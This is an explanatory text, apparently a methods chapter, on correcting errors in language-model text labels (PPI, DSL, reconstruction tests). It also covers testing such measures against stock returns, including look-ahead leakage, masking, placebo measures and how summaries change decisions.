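Suppose the model labels 38% of 5,000 long reports pessimistic. Coders label 250 other long reports, chosen at random from the same population. If this sample is typical, the model has 35 false positives and 15 misses in it, so it overstates the rate by (35 − 15) / 250, or 8 points. The corrected rate is 38 − 8, or 30%. For short reports, the model's rate is 24%. In a sample of 250 of them, it has 20 false positives and 10 misses, an error of 4 points, so the corrected rate is 24 − 4, or 20%. The corrected gap between long and short reports is again 10 points.

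The labels have to come from the population under study. A researcher who labelled only short reports and applied the 4-point error measured on them to long reports would get 34% instead of 30%.

The estimated error is itself uncertain, and this uncertainty has to go into the result:

variance of the corrected mean = variance of the proxy / N + variance of (proxy − gold label) / n

The correction removes bias even when the model's labels are inaccurate, but it greatly reduces the human labelling needed only when they are accurate. For the long reports, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The 250 gold labels alone also give 2.9 points, so the model's labels add almost nothing here. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, about what 870 gold labels would give on their own.

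The same subtraction works for a regression in which the proxy is the outcome. The researcher regresses the proxy on the explanatory variables, then regresses the proxy's error on the same variables in the labelled sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (Ludwig and colleagues print a plus sign in their formula, but their derivation and instructions call for subtraction.) If the only explanatory variable is whether a report is long, its coefficient is 14 points in the first regression and 4 in the second, so the corrected coefficient is 10. To get a standard error, Ludwig and colleagues suggest bootstrapping both samples, which means repeatedly redrawing texts from each and recalculating the result.

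The subtraction has to take a different form when the proxy is an explanatory variable, as when a researcher uses pessimism to explain hiring. Suppose hiring growth is 5 points lower at pessimistic companies. Among the short reports, 67% of those labelled pessimistic are actually pessimistic, and so are 5% of the rest. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to hiring, the measured difference is 5 × (0.67 − 0.05), or about 3 points. If the model also makes more mistakes about companies that are hiring unusually fast or slowly, the measured difference can be too large or too small.

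### A test on bills in Congress

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by policy topic. They related each topic to facts about the bill, such as whether its sponsor was a Democrat. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills and used a model's labels for all of them but human labels for only 250. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt.

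A 95% confidence interval should contain the true coefficient in 95% of simulations. The table gives the actual percentage for the median combination and for one at the 5th percentile.

| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
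| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

For the median combination, GPT-4o's uncorrected intervals were nearly as good as its corrected ones. But for some combinations, the uncorrected intervals missed the true value more than a third of the time, and a researcher couldn't identify those combinations without human labels. In every combination, the corrected estimates had a lower average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

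The correction also gives researchers much less reason to search for a favourable prompt. Whichever prompt they use, the corrected analysis estimates the result that human labels on all the bills would give, so changing the prompt should affect the estimate's precision more than its value.

### Two general methods

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this subtraction to other analyses, such as logistic regression. The researcher runs the analysis on the proxy as if it were correct. They then use the labelled sample to estimate how far, and in which direction, the result would move if gold labels replaced the proxy, and adjust it by that amount.

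Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in the same year, adds a step. The researcher first trains a statistical model on the labelled texts to predict the gold label from the proxy and the other variables. Each text then gets a new value:

new value = prediction + (r / π) × (gold label − prediction)

Here r is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher selected it for labelling. The researcher runs the planned analysis on the new values. To avoid predicting a text's label with a model trained on that text, the researcher splits the texts into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.

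Of the long reports that the language model labels pessimistic, 63% really are. DSL therefore gives such a report a prediction of 0.63 instead of 1. If π is 0.05, a report that the coders haven't labelled keeps its 0.63. One that they have labelled gets 0.63 + 20 × 0.37, or about 8, if they call it pessimistic, and about −12 if they don't. These values make no sense for a single report, but they average out to the right rate. Because DSL replaces the raw label with a better prediction, the standard error for the long reports falls from 2.9 points to about 2.4.

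The prediction step makes DSL better suited to word counts and hedge rates. Subtracting an expert's risk rating from a word count is meaningless because the two are in different units, but DSL can first learn what rating to expect for a given count. If the count predicts the rating poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased however wrong the predictions are, as long as the selection probabilities are known.

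Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four sets of texts labelled by four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran logistic regressions with four explanatory variables and measured how close each method's coefficients came to those from a complete set of expert labels. On average, both methods came closer than the same number of expert labels used alone, and DSL came closer than PPI at nearly every sample size.

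DSL was less consistent, however. On a set of texts about misinformation, it did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the reason, but they suggest the weighting may be responsible, since values such as 8 and −12 let a few labelled texts have a large effect on the result.

Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. For Ludwig and colleagues, 125 were enough, but their regressions were simpler. A researcher could plan for at least 200 labels, or more if the comparison involves small subgroups, and report the estimate from the expert labels alone next to the corrected one. If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, something has probably gone wrong.

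Keeping the language model's probabilities, where they are available, also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using all the label probabilities, instead of only the most likely label, can make the correction more precise.

### When people are a poor standard

A correction makes the proxy agree with the gold labels on average, including their mistakes. Suppose 30% of long reports are pessimistic, but the coders get tired and miss a fifth of those. They would find 24%, and the corrected rate would also be 24%. Averaging over more coders doesn't help if they all tend to miss the same reports.

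*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to cases where the human coders make mistakes. Two coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the right label for a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. The expert can review most of the texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also review some on which they agreed, because both coders can make the same mistake.

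Chew and Williams ran simulations with 50,000 texts. Coders labelled 10% of the texts, and the expert then reviewed 10% to 25% of the labelled ones. When the coders' labels contained useful information, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The method assumes that the expert is right, or at least that the expert's judgment is what the researcher wants to measure.

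Supposedly human labels sometimes come from language models. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. A researcher who hires them may be checking one model's labels against another's.

Human labels are also the wrong baseline for some constructs, such as a model's internal confidence, which readers can't see. When readers disagree about how certain "possible" sounds, a majority label discards that disagreement, which may be part of what the researcher wants to know.

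Some concepts are so vague that experts can't agree on a labelling procedure. A researcher could define the concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, but the definition would change with every new model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend studying where the model and the experts disagree, which may help clarify the concept.

### Hansen's reconstruction test

Hansen proposes a test that needs no human labels. If a label captures something important about a text, a language model that receives only the label and a general description should be able to write similar texts. For a bank's annual report labelled "negative", the steps are:

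1. The model writes 100 passages about how market conditions could affect a bank's clients, all with negative sentiment.
2. A program converts each passage and the original into embeddings and calculates their average similarity.
3. To set a threshold, the program puts passages that the model wrote from the same label in the place of the original and repeats the calculation. The original fails if its similarity is lower than about 95% of these results.

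The main test is informative only if the model passes two other tests first. When the model labels the passages it wrote, at least 90% of its labels must match the ones it wrote them from. Passages written from different labels must also differ clearly from one another.

Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts. All five passed with three sentiment labels, though the bank's report only just did (0.623 against a threshold of 0.620). With five labels, two texts failed because the model gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative. The test also showed that the model had wrongly said the bank's report discussed investments.

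These results show that the method can detect categories that a model doesn't apply consistently, which is useful before spending money on coders. It is much less clear whether the method can tell right labels from wrong ones. Hansen tested this on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. The table shows how often the model's labels passed when they matched the human labels and when they didn't.

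| Sentences | Model's label | Passed, people agreed with the model | Passed, people chose "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coders agreed | Positive | 67% of 24 | 60% of 5 |
| All coders agreed | Negative | 93% of 14 | 100% of 2 |
| 50–66% of coders agreed | Positive | 58% of 26 | 50% of 26 |
| 50–66% of coders agreed | Negative | 85% of 13 | 100% of 3 |

The pass rates hardly depend on whether people agreed with the label. Hansen suggests that the model's labels reflect information that the coders missed. For example, the model labelled a sentence about machinery for a new plywood mill "positive", while all the coders labelled it "neutral", although a new mill could well affect the share price. Hansen may be right in some cases, but a model that uses "positive" too freely would also write sentences about new mills when asked for positive news, so its label would pass whether or not the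 coders had missed something.

Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss the error if a model swapped "positive" and "negative" both when labelling and when writing, because the two mistakes would cancel out. Hansen considers this very unlikely. It is more plausible that a model consistently uses a somewhat different definition of the concept from the researcher's. The test would miss this too, because the same model does the labelling and the writing.

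The test can also reject good labels, and it doesn't work for texts such as hate speech, which a model may recognise but refuse to write. It doesn't estimate how the errors differ between short and long reports, so a researcher can't use it to correct a regression. Dropping every text that fails the test could make the results worse, because the remaining texts would no longer be a random sample.

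### Using several models in place of labels

Researchers can also infer the error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect measurements, as Zhang and Martinez do with repeated draws from one model. Three yes-or-no labels for each text can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. These are enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the true rate and two error rates for each of the three labellers. This works only if the labellers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

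*Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) shows that the assumption of independent errors is not credible for language models. It cites a comparison of 349 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Dell and Rambachan also tested pairs of prompts for independence on the Congress bills and on speeches about immigration. The departure from independence was 3 to 6 times the threshold for statistical significance for the bills and 8 to 20 times for the speeches.

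Dell and Rambachan describe a more cautious method that replaces the independence assumption with limits, taken from benchmark tests, on how accurate the models are and how often they make the same mistakes. It gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. A researcher might report, for example, that one party's speeches are more favourable to immigration unless the models are at least ten points less accurate on speeches than on the benchmarks. But most benchmarks consist of exam questions and programming problems, and a model's score on those poorly predicts how well it reads a speech. Dell and Rambachan still regard a random sample with expert labels as the cleanest solution. Because a model can label the rest, the experts only have to label that sample and can do it carefully.

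## Testing a measure against market outcomes

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, but exchanges record share prices every day, so economists often test text measures against those prices. If a score reflects how good a piece of news is for a company, the company's shares should do better after a high score than after a low one.

### From a share price to a regression

A share may rise only because the whole market rose. The abnormal return removes that part of the movement:

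abnormal return = return on the share − return on the market

Suppose three companies publish reports on a day when the market rises 1%, and a language model scores each report as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for shareholders.

| Company | Score | Return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| C | −1 | −0.6% | −1.6% |

A regression of the abnormal returns on the scores has a slope of 1.8, so each extra point goes with an abnormal return 1.8 percentage points higher. The return has to come from the first trading day when investors could have acted on the report. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, therefore match a report that arrives after the market closes with the next trading day's return.

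A real study has thousands of reports and more variables:

abnormal return = a + β × new score + δ × older score + controls + error

The older score might be a word-list count, and the controls might include company size and industry. β measures how returns vary with the new score among companies with the same older score and controls. If β stays large while δ drops to about zero, the new score contains the older score's information about returns and adds to it.

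To test a measure of risk, the researcher replaces the return with the share's volatility in the following weeks, as Kim and colleagues did for their counts of words about political and climate risk. The controls should include volatility before the report, because volatile shares tend to stay volatile.

### Scoring headlines with GPT-4

Several later studies borrow their design from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023; latest version October 2025). Lopez-Lira and Tang used 159,137 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021. They asked the model whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, and recorded "yes" (good) as 1, "no" (bad) as −1 and "unknown" as 0.

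One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had ended its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned to buy back its own shares. The headline's commercial sentiment score for Humana was positive (0.65), but GPT-4 classified it as bad news because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

Most of the headlines appeared overnight. Shares with headlines that GPT-4 rated good opened 1.27% above the previous close on average, and shares with headlines it rated bad opened 1.79% below it. A portfolio that bought the first group and bet against the second would have gained on 93.3% of days. That figure is for the whole portfolio each day, so the ratings were right less often for single headlines. Ordinary investors couldn't earn this return, because they would have to trade before the news appeared. But the result shows that, on average, GPT-4's ratings are similar to investors'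 own readings of the headlines.

Prices then kept moving in the same direction, which economists call drift. An investor who traded at the opening price after the news and closed the position that evening would have gained 34 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day before costs. The strategy made money on 58% of days, and 26 of the 34 basis points came from betting against shares with bad news. The drift was much stronger for the smallest companies, where each extra point of score went with a return 49 basis points higher, compared with 9 for the rest. When Lopez-Lira and Tang put GPT-4's score and the commercial score in the same regression, only GPT-4's still predicted the drift.

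Trading costs would consume much of the gain. The strategy's daily turnover was about 190% of the portfolio, so a cost of 10 basis points per round trip would reduce the daily gain by about 19 basis points, to 15. At 20 basis points, the daily cost of 38 basis points would exceed the gain.

The returns also shrank over time. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility and scaled to a year, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices absorbed news faster as investors began using language models. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so it can hardly explain the first drop. Market conditions also changed over the period. Returns from 2021 and 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what the same scores would earn now.

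### What a model remembers

Lopez-Lira and Tang used only headlines from after the end of GPT-4's training data. Older text carries a risk of look-ahead leakage, because the training data may already include the outcome being predicted. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama-3.3-70B whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given date, without showing it any news. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The shares rose roughly 318% that day.

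They repeated this for the dates that followed 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. In about 23% of cases, "up" and "down" had a combined probability of at least 0.95, as if the model had memorized the day. Its answers predicted actual returns, although the prompt contained only a name, a stock symbol and a date. For dates in 2024, after the training data ended, the model almost always answered "unknown", and the remaining signal did not predict returns.

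Leakage can also change the text a model writes. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) had a model read earnings calls from September to November 2019 and predict each company's risks for 2020. "COVID-19", a word that did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In a study that measures risk by word count, such passages would raise a company's score even though nobody on the call could have mentioned the pandemic. Telling the model to ignore later information did not remove the problem. The model could also pick the winners of House elections from candidates' biographies with 70% to 80% accuracy, even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%.

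Gao and colleagues estimated how much a model's recall adds to the effect of its headline scores by letting that effect vary with the strength of recall. On average, a one-point higher score went with a next-day return 21 basis points higher. The estimate was 14 basis points with no recall and 30 with certain recall, so about two-thirds of the average effect would remain without recall.

That estimate has a weakness, because a model's recall is best for dramatic days, when any accurate reading of the news would also go with larger price movements. Gao and colleagues point out that recall no longer makes a significant difference in 2024. But recall was near zero for every company that year, so the 2024 data can hardly test the question. A better check would let the score's effect vary with news coverage and volatility as well.

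### Defences against leakage

The simplest defence is to test only on text from after the training cutoff. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 sample, each additional point of headline score was associated with 44 basis points, twice the earlier figure, so headline scores do not depend on memory alone. The results were less favourable in a second test, in which the model read earnings calls and predicted whether companies would invest more. Each step up its scale was associated with an increase in investment of 0.55% of assets before the cutoff and 0.23% after it, though the later sample covers only three quarters and uses different controls.

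Comparing the two periods does not isolate the effect of leakage, because markets also change. Lopez-Lira and Tang's Sharpe ratio fell by four-fifths within a sample entirely after the cutoff. A hosted model's cutoff may also be uncertain. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using open models with fixed, published weights and testing them on documents that appeared after the model's release or training cutoff.

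Another defence is to hide the company's identity. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company and product names with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 score both versions of each headline. They used one set of headlines from across the web and another from Thomson Reuters about large companies in the S&P 500. The table gives the average daily return, in basis points, from buying stocks on good news and shorting them on bad news.

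| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web | After cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Masking raised the returns before the cutoff, though it should have lowered them if leakage mainly helped the model. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the original headline as bad for Allergan and the masked one as good. The shares rose 6% at first, and the deal collapsed six months later. Training data about the collapse may have influenced the model's answer to the original headline, and this form of leakage would lose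 money for a one-day trader.

Masking therefore shows only the combined effect of helpful and harmful knowledge, and the difference it makes could be small even if both effects are large. It may also fail to hide the company. Sarkar and Vafa found that a model could name the company in 70% of earnings-call passages after they removed its name. When the model guessed the year of passages without dates, its guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with the real year. Headlines contain fewer clues, so masking probably works better on them.

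The most thorough defence is to train a model only on text from before the forecast. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models from scratch, each on web pages collected up to a different year between 2013 and 2024. They scored 61,290 headlines twice, once with the model whose data ended the year before the headline and once with the 2024 model, which could have seen what followed. They did the same with PIT, a family of somewhat larger models from another team. The figures are the change in next-day return, in basis points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

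| Model | Earlier text only | Latest version for all years | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 91% |
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 86% |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 61% |

The two models that had much predictive power keep most of it. Larger models can memorise more, so they might lose a bigger share.

Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is the coefficient on the difference between the two models' scores in a regression that also includes the clean model's score. It can be positive without any leakage, so it doesn't establish that leakage nearly doubled the effect. If two clean models score different headlines incorrectly, adding the second model's score to the first improves the prediction. Repeating the regression with two clean models, whose training data end one and two years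 before the headline, would show how much of the premium arises this way.

### What else a score may carry

Even without leakage, a score may predict returns because it reflects a company's size, industry or amount of news coverage. Glasserman and Lin found that, before the cutoff, average market value was $35 billion for companies whose web headlines GPT-3.5 classified as good, $42 billion for those with headlines classified as bad and $18 billion for the rest. The gap persisted after the cutoff. A researcher who used these scores without controlling for size could mistake a difference between large and small companies for an effect of tone.

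The financial results behind a report can also account for much of the correlation between a model's scores and returns. Wang and colleagues had 13 models score 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. Some prompts contained the section in which managers explain the results, while others contained only the company's rank, among companies that filed on the same day, on measures such as revenue, debt and profit growth. The table shows the average daily rank correlation between the scores of one model, Qwen3-32B, and abnormal returns.

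| Input | Day of the report | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' text | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Financial ranks | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Both | 0.076 | 0.039 |

The ranks alone predicted returns almost as well as the text on the first day and slightly better on the next. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the ranks did better on the first day (0.055 against 0.045) and worse on the next. The text contains many of the same results, so a good correlation is weak evidence that the model has measured the managers' tone. Many of the reports are also old enough that leakage may have raised all these figures.

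Measures of something other than good or bad news can also predict returns. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) scored headlines with six leading models and found that the scores differed substantially between models. Shares on which the models disagreed more later had lower returns, especially if outsiders had little information about the company. Disagreement may simply be greater for companies that are hard to value.

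### When a valid measure predicts nothing

A good measure can also fail to forecast returns because prices may already reflect the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang sorted their headlines by topic and calculated how many basis points prices moved in the direction of GPT-4's score.

| Topic | Initial reaction | Later drift |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and revenue | 337 | −5 |
| Clinical trials | 309 | −11 |
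| Strategic partnerships | 93 | 4 |
| Share dealing by company insiders | 71 | 26 |
| Dividends | 46 | 22 |

The drift for the first three topics is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4's scores for earnings news matched the largest initial price movements, but a researcher who looked only at drift would conclude that it could not interpret that news.

This problem affects measures of risk even on the day of the report. Suppose a company has faced a dangerous lawsuit for two years and describes it again in this year's report. A good measure gives the company a high score, but the share price doesn't move because investors already knew about the lawsuit. Investors may even earn a higher average return on the shares as compensation for the risk, so it isn't clear in advance whether the coefficient should be positive or negative. Volatility is a better outcome to test against, since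 the share price should fluctuate more as the verdict approaches.

### Placebo measures

A placebo measure shares a proxy's incidental features but not its connection to the construct. If the proxy is the length of a risk summary, one placebo is the length of the original document. Another is the length of the same model's summary of an unrelated topic, such as the introductions and procedural remarks that open an earnings call.

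A placebo may predict the outcome even when the real measure is valid, so the researcher has to put both in one regression. In this invented example, the length of the risk summary correlates at 0.10 with later volatility and at 0.6 with the length of the unrelated summary. All variables have a standard deviation of one, so a regression on a single measure gives a coefficient equal to that measure's correlation with volatility.

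| Coefficient on later volatility | Length reflects risk | Length reflects something else |
|---|---|---|
| Risk summary alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated summary alone | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Risk summary, both in the regression | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated summary, both in the regression | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Where length reflects risk, the placebo predicts volatility only because it correlates with the risk summary, and its coefficient disappears when both are present. In the last column, the risk summary loses most of its coefficient instead. The coefficient for the risk summary in the combined regression is

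(r_xy − r_xz × r_zy) / (1 − r_xz²)

where x is the risk summary, z the unrelated summary and y volatility. In the last column this is (0.10 − 0.6 × 0.15) / 0.64, or 0.02.

The two placebos detect different problems. Document length captures the effect of size, but companies in trouble often have more to explain, so controlling for length can remove some of the real signal. An unrelated summary also captures the model's habits, such as writing a fixed amount about every piece of a long document. If the measure is a ratio, like Kim and colleagues' risk words per word of transcript, the placebo should have the same denominator, because short calls tend to raise every such ratio.

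Prompts can also serve as placebos. Gao and colleagues test for memory by asking the model about a date without giving it a headline. Another placebo is to give the model a different company's data. If scores based on the wrong company's figures predict returns as well as scores based on the right ones, the model is not using the figures.

### How summaries change a decision

When a measure comes from a summary, the market test also depends on what the summary left out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 management sections and 297 earnings calls from large American companies in 2025. Language models condensed each document to a short list of points. Two other models then read either the full document or the list and rated the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish.

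With a plain instruction to GPT-5.4 mini, the lists were about 4% as long as the management sections and changed the judgment for 31.5% of the sections. Some of these changes are random, because the judging models gave a different judgment for 7.0% of the sections when they reread the full text. For earnings calls, the lists changed 24.9% of the judgments and rereading changed 5.7%. Allowing longer lists did not bring the rate of changes close to the rate from rereading.

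The lists tended to keep headline results and drop the comparisons and warnings that put them in context. These comparisons and warnings made up 25% of the management sections but 9% of the lists. Lee and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding omitted facts back to lists that had changed a judgment. Restoring context recovered the original judgment in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts recovered it in 16% to 19%, so extra length explains only part of the improvement. For earnings calls, the difference was smaller (33% against 19% to 27%). Asking GPT-5.4 mini to keep the context reduced the share of judgments that changed for the management sections from 31.5% to 21.2%.

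The judgment from the full document could also be wrong, so a changed judgment is not necessarily worse. All the judges were language models, and human analysts might react differently. Lee and colleagues give some market evidence from a commercial forecasting product that ranked companies by expected return over the next quarter. Compared with full documents, plain summaries lowered the correlation between predicted and actual returns by about 13%. A method that checked competing summaries against the original raised it by 8%. These results cover only about 100 companies over three quarters, so chance could account for much of the difference.
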